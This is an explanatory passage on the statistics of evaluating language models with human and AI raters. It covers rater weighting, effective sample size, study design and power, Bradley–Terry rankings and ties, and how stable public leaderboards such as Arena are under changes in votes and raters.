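In am-ELO, a rater's "ability" means consistency with the overall ranking. If most raters like long answers and the top models write them, someone who sincerely prefers short answers may get a negative ability. Liu and colleagues prove that each vote such a rater casts for a model lowers that model's score. This is worse than ignoring the minority, because their votes count for the other side. Dawid–Skene can also reverse the votes of a rater who consistently disagrees with the rest.

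Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding raters with low ability, and say that a platform could pay raters in proportion to their ability. Such payments would give raters a financial reason to vote for whichever model they expect others to prefer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of ability is simplistic.

In the ten-item dataset, these methods may discount a rater on very little evidence. If the same rater cast all six dissenting votes, the other two would match the majority on every item, and Dawid–Skene would estimate that they are almost never wrong. X's win rate would be 70%, the same as if the organisers had removed the dissenting rater.

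Defenders of weighting can reply that equal weights aren't neutral either. With equal weights, people who vote at random pull every win rate towards 50%, and a rater who has misunderstood the question counts as much as one who hasn't. For prompts with right answers, such as arithmetic, a rater who keeps disagreeing with several careful people is probably wrong, so there is little reason to protect that rater's votes as a different perspective.

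This reply is convincing for arithmetic but much less so for open-ended prompts. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding raters with lower agreement didn't make their reward model (a model trained to predict people's preferences) more accurate. Low-confidence votes were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

Evidence also suggests that disagreement often comes from the item rather than the rater. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the political texts that divided three trained coders also tended to divide crowdworkers and AI models. Clarifying vague instructions made people agree more. The raters were classifying texts rather than stating preferences, but in either kind of task, a rater who happened to get many ambiguous items could look unreliable.

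Organisers who weight raters' votes should also publish the unweighted win rate. If the two rates differ much, they should look at how the raters with low weights voted. If those raters keep choosing the shorter answer, they probably have different tastes and their votes should count in full. If their choices follow no pattern and they also fail items with known answers, there is a good case for giving their votes less weight.

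## How many raters and how many items a win rate needs

Three votes on one item contain less information about a win rate than one vote on each of three items. If a prompt suits model X, all three raters are more likely to choose X, so the second and third votes partly repeat the first. An analyst who treats all the votes as independent will report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Effective sample size

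The standard correction divides the number of votes by a factor that grows with the correlation between votes on the same item. With $N$ items, $K$ votes on each and a correlation of $\rho$, the votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{NK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. This is the effective sample size.

If the analyst labels votes by model, $\rho$ is close to Krippendorff's alpha. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) calculated both in a pilot for *PainterBench*, a test of how creatively AI agents draw. For ratings of creativity, $\rho$ was 0.33 and alpha was 0.31, and for ratings of how recognisable a drawing was, $\rho$ was 0.42 and alpha was 0.41.

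Alpha computed from votes labelled by position would give the wrong correction. The two raters who each picked X on a random 90% of items had an alpha of 0.64 by this labelling, but their votes were independent and need no correction.

If 100 items get three votes each, the win rate is near 50% and $\rho$ is 0.4, the 300 votes carry as much information as 300/1.8, or about 167, independent votes. The margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) is then 7.6 percentage points. Ignoring the correlation would give 5.7 points, which is the correct margin for 300 items with one vote each. Adding raters can't reduce the margin that far with only 100 items, because the effective sample size can't exceed $N/\rho$. Here that limit is 250 votes, which gives a margin of 6.2 points.

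In the ten-item dataset, alpha is 0.17, so the 30 votes give about as much information as 22 independent votes. X's win rate of 63.3% therefore has a margin of error of about 20 points instead of 17. The analyst can get nearly the same margin without the formula by calculating X's vote share on each item and treating the ten shares as the data.

High agreement therefore makes extra votes on an item less useful for estimating a win rate. A second vote would add nothing if raters always agreed, and would be as useful as a vote on a new item if $\rho$ were 0.

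### More items or more votes per item

For a fixed number of votes, one vote per item normally gives the most precise vote share. Two studies of related tasks support this.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark the errors in several systems' translations of each of 181 documents. They then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies. System rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings per translation on half as many documents. They warn that this may not hold for less expert raters, who could differ more from each other.

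Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, got the same result with crowdworkers from Prolific. Agreement on individual summaries was low, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.43. Yet when they split the data into halves that shared neither raters nor documents, the average scores of the five sources of summaries correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 between the halves. With only five pairs of scores, however, one very good or very bad source can easily dominate the correlation.

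With only one vote per item, organisers can't measure agreement or use majority labels, so a sensible compromise is to collect a second vote on some items. With 300 votes and a $\rho$ of 0.4, they could collect two votes on each of 100 items and one vote on each of another 100. The margin on the win rate would be 6.4 points, compared with 5.7 for one vote on each of 300 items, and they would know percentage agreement to within about nine points.

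The calculation changes when items are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each prompt or a model takes hours to produce each output. If preparing an item costs $c_i$ and a vote costs $c_v$, the most precise vote share for a given budget comes from about

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_i}{c_v}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

votes per item. This derivation assumes that every rater judges only one item. At \$20 per item, \$2 per vote and a $\rho$ of 0.4, the best number is four. A budget of \$2,800 would pay for 100 items with four votes each, for a margin of 7.3 points, or 127 items with one vote each, for a margin of 8.7.

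### Raters who judge many items

Votes from the same person are also correlated, as with the crowdworkers who judged several turns of one conversation.

A similar derivation covers both kinds of dependence. If each rater casts $M$ votes, and votes by the same rater on different items have a correlation of $r$, the number of votes should be divided by

$$1+(K-1)\rho+(M-1)r$$

Even a small $r$ matters when $M$ is large. The table shows five ways to collect 300 votes when $\rho$ is 0.4 and $r$ is 0.05. At that $r$, raters' personal win rates for X have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

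| Design | Items | Votes are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, all judging the same 100 items | 100 | 44 | 14.7 points |
| 3 raters, each with 100 items of their own | 300 | 50 | 13.8 points |
| 60 raters, five items each, three raters per item | 100 | 150 | 8.0 points |
| 60 raters, each with five items of their own | 300 | 250 | 6.2 points |
| 300 raters, one item each | 300 | 300 | 5.7 points |

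With only three raters, tripling the number of items hardly helps. An analyst who treated the votes in the first row as independent would find a statistically significant difference between two equally good models about 45% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Steen and Markert found nearly as large an error in simulations based on their real ratings. With three raters and 100 documents, standard tests wrongly indicated a difference between equally good systems in about 40% of trials. Steen and Markert also surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries and found that only 26 fully described which raters had judged which summaries, so few readers could have spotted the problem in published work.

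*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes the same limit for AI judges. Each judge may favor particular models, and only adding more judges can average out those biases. When judges scored single answers from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench's questions, no number of questions could make one judge's scores meet the conventional standard of reliability. When they compared pairs of answers, the biases almost disappeared and one judge was enough. Human raters' biases might also be weaker in pairwise comparisons, but Anand's result doesn't show that they are.

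### The multi-level bootstrap

An ordinary bootstrap, like the one used earlier for alpha, resamples items but keeps the same raters. A multi-level bootstrap also resamples the raters, again with replacement. The analyst then calculates the win rate from the drawn raters' votes on the drawn items, counting a vote twice if its item or its rater was drawn twice.

If one person cast all six dissenting votes in the ten-item dataset, that person chose X on 50% of items and the other two chose X on 70%. When three raters are drawn with replacement and the items are held fixed, 30% of draws leave out the dissenter and give a win rate of 70%, while 4% contain only the dissenter and give 50%. The interval then reflects the possibility that another group would have had more dissenters or none, although three raters are too few to estimate this well.

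Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much it matters to keep track of raters. They used three datasets in which people had labelled text as safe, toxic or offensive:

- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 raters judged every one.
- The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 comments from social media and 17,280 raters, who worked in batches of 20 comments.
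- D3code has 4,554 items and 4,309 raters from 21 countries.

The team resampled these datasets in three ways. The first drew a single group of raters and used it for all items. The second drew raters separately for each item, which ignores that the same person judged other items. The third drew whole batches, then items and raters within each batch.

In each simulation, model A's answers came from the same pool as the human reference answers. Model B's answers were similar, but a fraction of them were changed at random. A good test should detect that A matches people better. The table shows the smallest number of human answers at which the test reached significance (p < 0.05) when that fraction was 30%, and the number of answers per item that gave the lowest p-value.

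| Dataset and measure | Ignoring who the raters were | Tracking raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 answers, 40 per item | 5,000 answers, 40 per item |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 answers, 40 per item | 1,000 answers, 100 per item |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 answers, 1 per item | 2,500 answers, 1 per item |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 answers, 9 per item | 1,000 answers, 20 per item |

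Tracking which rater gave each answer raised the p-values. For accuracy on DICES, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045 with the same number of answers. Studies that ignore raters' identities therefore overstate the strength of their evidence.

The exact numbers in the table are less certain because Pandita and colleagues tried only a few totals. The fivefold increase from 500 to 2,500 is only two steps on their scale. Above 20 answers per item, they tried values only in steps of 20. The number of raters per item rose for mean absolute error but not for accuracy.

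### Why some studies recommend more raters per item

Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item. This doesn't contradict the advice to collect one vote on each of many items, because the two recommendations concern different measures.

Mean absolute error compares a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers on each item. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a model that predicts 60% is exactly right. But with only five human answers, the observed share will differ from 60% by an average of 17 points, and the model will appear to be off by that much. With 100 answers, the average difference is about four points. Adding items can't remove this error, because differences in either direction count as error. In a vote share, however, items that happen to get too many votes for X tend to cancel out those that get too few.

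Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, also found that the best design depended on the measure. More answers per item helped most with mean absolute error, while more items helped most with "Wins" (the number of items on which one model's answers are closer to people's answers than the other model's are, not a win rate from human preferences). However, Pandita and colleagues later got their best results for Wins on DICES with 100 answers per item.

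Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 or fewer human answers could be enough for at least one measure on every dataset they tried, but this almost always took more than ten answers per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise that work as a rule that checking a model against the majority label calls for more items, while capturing the range of opinion calls for more raters. The accuracy results for toxicity fit this rule, but those for DICES don't, perhaps because a few raters often produce the wrong majority when opinion is closely divided.

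For pairwise comparisons, more items are better if the goal is to estimate the share of votes that X gets. Estimating the share of items on which most people prefer X requires more raters per item, because the majority among three raters will often differ from the majority among everyone.

### Statistical power

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

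*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one of two chatbots. A study with 100 people has more than an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, and a study with 25 people has about a 30% chance. If the smaller study does find a significant win for the better chatbot, it overstates the win rate, because at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) must choose that chatbot for the result to be significant.

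Card and colleagues surveyed human evaluations from a major language-technology conference in 2019. Most used three ratings per item, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. Under typical assumptions, three raters and 100 items had adequate power only if the models differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. Card and colleagues particularly recommend using more raters per item, but their simulations compared three raters per item with ten without reducing the number of items, so the total number of ratings also increased.

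A win rate needs roughly $1.96/d^2$ independent votes for 80% power, where $d$ is its distance from 50%. (The 1.96 matches the usual multiplier for a 95% interval only by coincidence.) The table assumes no ties, a $\rho$ of 0.4 and a different rater for every vote.

| True win rate | Votes needed with one per item | Items needed with three votes each | Total votes with three each |
|---|---|---|---|
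| 52% | 4,900 | 2,940 | 8,820 |
| 55% | 785 | 471 | 1,413 |
| 60% | 196 | 118 | 354 |
| 65% | 87 | 52 | 156 |

If each of Cohere's 350 general prompts received one independent vote, that evaluation had 80% power to detect only win rates of about 57.5% or more. A result such as 50.4% is therefore weak evidence either that Command A was ahead or that the two models were equally good. Evaluations with AI judges have the same problem. Anand collected 53 published win-rate comparisons and estimated that 70% of the differences were too small for the benchmarks, at their usual size, to detect.

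### Planning a study

Organisers can work out the size of a study before they collect the main votes.

1. **Choose the smallest difference that matters.** If a win rate of 55% would justify switching models but 52% wouldn't, the study needs about 785 independent votes.
2. **Run a pilot with several votes per item.** It gives estimates of $\rho$ and of the share of ties. To allow for ties, divide the number of votes by the share that pick a winner. If 15% of votes are ties, 785 becomes about 924.
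3. **Limit the number of votes per person.** A small pilot can't measure $r$ well, because 20 votes from one person have a standard deviation of 11 points by chance alone. If $r$ is 0.05 and each rater casts ten votes, the 924 votes become about 1,340.
4. **Set the overlap.** Second votes on 100 items are enough for a rough measure of agreement. With a $\rho$ of 0.4, the whole study then needs about 1,400 votes on 1,300 items, from 140 raters.
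5. **Simulate the result.** Card and colleagues suggest generating thousands of artificial datasets with the assumed difference and correlations, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it finds the difference.

The pilot's estimate of $\rho$ will be uncertain, and which end of its confidence interval is the cautious choice depends on the goal. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender wanted a reliable average score for every drawing, which requires more raters when agreement is low. Their pilot of 30 drawings suggested seven raters per drawing, but they used the lower end of the interval and recruited 12. Alpha in the main study was 0.25 rather than the pilot's 0.31, so seven raters would probably have missed the target reliability. For a win rate with several votes per item, the upper end is the cautious choice, because the same number of votes gives a less precise win rate when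 $\rho$ is higher.

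## When disagreement changes the ranking of models

Public leaderboards rank hundreds of models, and many pairs have been compared too rarely to give a useful win rate. Ranking models by overall win rate would be unfair, because one that was mostly compared with weak models would place too high. Ranking sites therefore use the votes to estimate a score for each model. When scores are close, changes in the votes that would hardly affect a single win rate can change the order.

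### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every AI model $i$ a score $R_i$ and assumes that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. On the scale that Arena uses, the formula is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

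A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. When the lead is small, every seven points add about one percentage point to the chance of winning.

The software looks for the scores that make the actual votes most likely. At those scores, each model's expected number of wins in the comparisons it was part of equals its actual number. The scores also predict results for pairs of models that raters never compared. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5), so A should beat C 69% of the time.

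Arena originally used Elo ratings, which change after every game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. Elo suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a fixed version of an AI model should stay about equally good, so it makes sense to fit all its votes at once.

A single score per model can't represent every pattern of tastes. Suppose a third of raters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. Bradley–Terry would give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair. The confidence intervals that Chiang and colleagues use allow for Bradley–Terry being wrong, but they wouldn't reveal this cycle.

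### Ties in the ranking

The basic formula does not account for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's solution, which is to count each win or loss as two games with the same result and each tie as one win and one loss. This is the same as counting a tie as half a win for each model.

The statistician Roger Davidson proposed another approach in 1970. His version adds a parameter $\nu$ for how readily raters call a tie. If $s_i=10^{R_i/400}$, the probability of a tie is

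$$\frac{\nu\sqrt{s_is_j}}{s_i+s_j+\nu\sqrt{s_is_j}}$$

In Davidson's model with $\nu=0.5$, raters call a tie in 20% of comparisons between equal models, and in 17% when one model wins four times as often as it loses. Davidson's model therefore treats ties as evidence that two models are close, and can predict how often raters will call one.

Arena also publishes a version of its ranking without ties. In the full table from mid-November 2026, the first model was 87 points ahead of the 100th. Without ties, the lead was 113 points, because ties pull scores together. Excluding ties also removed about a quarter of the leading models' votes, which widened their confidence intervals. The first eight places stayed the same, but an Anthropic model rose from 11th to ninth, passing one model from Google and one from Meta.

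### How close the neighbours are

The models in places 33 to 49 of the full table scored between 1472 and 1476. Four points correspond to about 0.6 percentage points of win rate, so a change that small could move a model by 16 places.

Collecting more votes shrinks the margin of error only slowly. If two models are one point apart and face opponents of similar strength, each would need roughly 900,000 votes before the gap exceeded its margin of error, assuming independent votes and no ties. By 22 November, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, an average of about 43,000 votes per model, since each vote involves two models.

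Even with unlimited votes, the order could depend on who had voted.

### Two groups of raters and one ranking

*Whose Gold?* tests this by ranking the same models twice, once with crowdworkers' votes and once with experts' votes. This short paper by Anik Jha uses only two datasets with six models each, so its numbers are fairly rough.

The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref items where each group was unanimous, but both ranked the six models in the same order. On MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's authors with recruited experts. These groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items and also ranked the models in the same order.

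Experts and crowdworkers can disagree on individual comparisons and still give a model the same win rate, because their disagreements can cancel out. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons and the two groups pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If the experts favour the model in 46 of these and the crowdworkers favour it in the other 46, its win rate is the same with either group. Even if the split is 56 to 36, its win rate differs by only two percentage points.

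The actual changes were about that size. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the MultiPref models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Some of this variation was probably due to chance. Each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons, and raters disagreed enough on single items that two groups of the same kind of rater would also have produced shifts with a standard deviation of about one point.

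Two models swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping. The gaps between adjacent models in the MultiPref ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping but did not swap.

### Five ways to break a tie within a group

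MultiPref has only two raters from each group per item, and the two experts disagreed on half of the items. Any ranking that uses all 10,461 items therefore needs a rule for split votes. Jha tried four rules, and also tried leaving out every item on which either group was split. In the table, "first, second, tie" means that a split item gets whichever of its two votes comes earlier in that order.

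| Rule for split votes | Groups' labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Second, tie, first | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| First, tie, second | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The last rule reversed four of the 15 pairs of models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, which seems plausible, since the second output won 1.78 times as often as the first and the mirror-image rule changed nothing. Still, the last row alone would lead a reader to conclude that the choice of raters matters a great deal, and the first row alone that it doesn't, although both rows use the same votes.

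The share of items with opposite winners varies even more, from 2.5% to 29.8%. The 9.2% figure is the easiest to interpret because it needs no rule for split votes. However, it covers only the 28% of items on which neither group was split, and these were probably easier than average.

### Larger leaderboards

With six models, the gaps between neighbouring win rates are wide. Jha estimated what would happen to the ranking if more models were spaced evenly across the same range and a change of raters caused shifts as large as those seen among the six.

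| Number of models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

The general conclusion is hard to avoid, since 20 models can't all be far apart within a range of 20 points. The exact probabilities are less certain because they depend on the assumption that the models' shifts are independent and roughly normally distributed, and the only data on the shifts come from six models.

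To support the first row of the table, Jha resampled the real items and found that the order changed in 28% of trials, almost exactly the table's figure. The match is probably a coincidence, because the table assumes evenly spaced models and the real ones weren't. The closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, and applying the table's other assumptions to the real gaps gives at least a 60% chance that some pair swaps. Even spacing keeps a ranking most stable, so a real leaderboard with clusters of similar models would be less stable than the table suggests.

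However, the ranking could be more stable when it includes related models. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude models held five of the top eight places on Arena. If a different crowd liked Claude's style less, all five might fall together and stay in the same order relative to each other.

The condition "at least one changes place" is also easy to meet. On a list of 20 models, a swap between the 14th and 15th would be enough, and few people would care about that. In HUMAINE, the age groups' rankings differed from the overall ranking by an average of 2.8 places per model, which is a better guide to how far a typical model might move.

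### Replacing votes with random ones

Independent random votes shrink the gaps between models but shouldn't reverse their order on average. In a single dataset, though, chance will raise some models' win rates and lower others.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal took 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models and replaced some of the votes with random ones to see how the ranking changed. They treated the original ranking as correct and tracked the ranks of three models.

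| Model | Original place | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places, one up and one down. Llama-2-13B fell two places at 5% but rose five at 10%, so the shifts had no consistent direction.

These three models were also rare in the data. Together they appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, or at most about 1,800 each on average. Replacing 10% of a model's 1,800 votes would typically move its win rate by about half a percentage point in a random direction, or nearly four points of score. That is enough to move it five places if the models ranked near it are about a point apart. Replacing the same share of votes for a model with ten times as many would move its win rate about a third as far.

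The rank of a model with so few votes is already uncertain. In Arena's November table, a Tencent model with 2,157 votes ranked 174th, but its confidence interval ran from 148th to 196th. A move of five places is small by comparison. The experiment is better evidence that exact ranks are unreliable than that careless voters do great damage.

Deliberate manipulation is a separate danger, because people who all vote to promote the same model push its score in one direction.

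### Removing the most influential votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the scores. Refitting confirmed the changes they report, but removing even fewer votes might sometimes have been enough.

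| Dataset | Total results | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model: Vicuna-13B (43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Surprising results have the most influence on Bradley–Terry scores. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss affects its score nine times as much as a win.

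An AI judge, GPT-5.1, rated the two votes as atypical of what users would prefer, but they aren't necessarily mistakes. A strong model sometimes gives a bad answer, and a ranking that ignored all such cases would favour strong models. Deleting votes because of their effect on the winner would also let evaluators get whatever result they wanted.

Two votes can change the order only if the models were almost exactly level, so it hardly matters which one the site lists first. Basketball results, which don't depend on raters, were also very sensitive, so sensitivity alone is not evidence of careless rating.

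When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575) at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. In every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials that randomly removed 1% of the votes. The worst case shows how few votes separate two models, while random removal is closer to ordinary variation in the votes.

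MT-Bench was the steadiest of the AI rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. Both could help, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. MT-Bench also had only six models, and the results depend heavily on the gap in quality between the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1. Expert raters would not make two equally good models easier to rank.

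### How public rankings report uncertainty

Arena prints a confidence interval next to each score in its full table. It also gives a "rank spread", which Arena calculates from the intervals:

- The best possible place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst possible place is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

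In the earlier system that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank was its best possible place, so several models could share first place. Arena now gives every model a separate rank and uses the rank spread to show the uncertainty.

| Model | Place | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
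| Muse Wonder | 3 | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

Carbon's four-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points. The Chinese technology site IT之家 sensibly called the two Gemini models joint first in its weekly summary of the rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A week later the lead was seven points, and IT之家 still treated the two as close.

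Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule counts too many pairs as ties. Carbon (1–3) and Claude Opus 5.5 (3–10) are tied under this rule, although their confidence intervals don't overlap. Argon and Muse Wonder are also tied, although their scores differ by 11 points and the margin of error for that difference is about eight, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent. A confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores would be more useful to someone choosing between them.

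Readers can also miss the uncertainty. Arena's overview page for 22 November put Carbon "7 points above rank 2" and listed the leading scores without intervals. A 7-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%.

LLM Stats, a smaller site, publishes only a cautious score, equal to the estimate minus three standard deviations. This prevents a new model from reaching the top after a few lucky votes, but it also makes the score depend on the number of votes as well as on quality. If Arena did the same, Argon would have about 1514 points and Carbon about 1511, so Argon would move from second place to first, mainly because more people had voted on it.

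All these intervals mostly describe the uncertainty from a limited number of votes, and Arena deals with some other problems separately. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 Arena has filtered out users whose voting patterns look arbitrary, and has marked some newly released models' scores as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula so that the biases no longer count towards a model's score.

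The code released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lets outsiders check the calculations, but they can't tell from the code or the intervals how the results would change if a different group of people voted. If a new crowd shifted models' scores as much as the scores differ between MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts, the change in the gap between two models would have a standard deviation of about 18 points on Arena's scale. This figure is a rough conversion from a different dataset, but it is much larger than the ±3 to ±6 that Arena reports for most leading models.

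### Which uses can tolerate disagreement

Disagreement has little effect on the ranking when the models are far apart. The first and 100th models in Arena's November table were 87 points apart, which implies that the first would win about 62% of the time. A shift of two or three percentage points would still leave it ahead. The experts who rejudged old Arena battles gave GPT-4-Turbo a larger lead than users had, but both groups preferred it to its weaker opponents.

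The order of models with similar scores is much less reliable. The top 11 models in that table were within 30 points of each other, or about 4.3 percentage points of win rate. *Whose Gold?* estimates a 5% chance that two models that far apart would swap places. A buyer could reasonably shortlist those 11, then choose by price or by testing them on the buyer's own work. A model's rise from sixth to fourth is very weak evidence that it is better than the models it passed. Weighting raters by their estimated ability doesn't remove this problem, since it also requires deciding whose preferences count.

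Disagreement affects labels for single items the most, because errors and differences in taste cannot cancel out. Developers use such labels to train reward models and to check whether AI judges agree with people. *Whose Gold?* compared three AI judges with human raters on MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap agreed with crowdworkers 53.8% of the time and with experts 46.9%. When Jha included items on which a judge changed its verdict after the outputs swapped places, the gaps were only two to four points, and for two of the judges the evidence could not rule out a gap of zero. Developers who report how often a judge agrees with humans should still say whether those humans were crowdworkers or experts.
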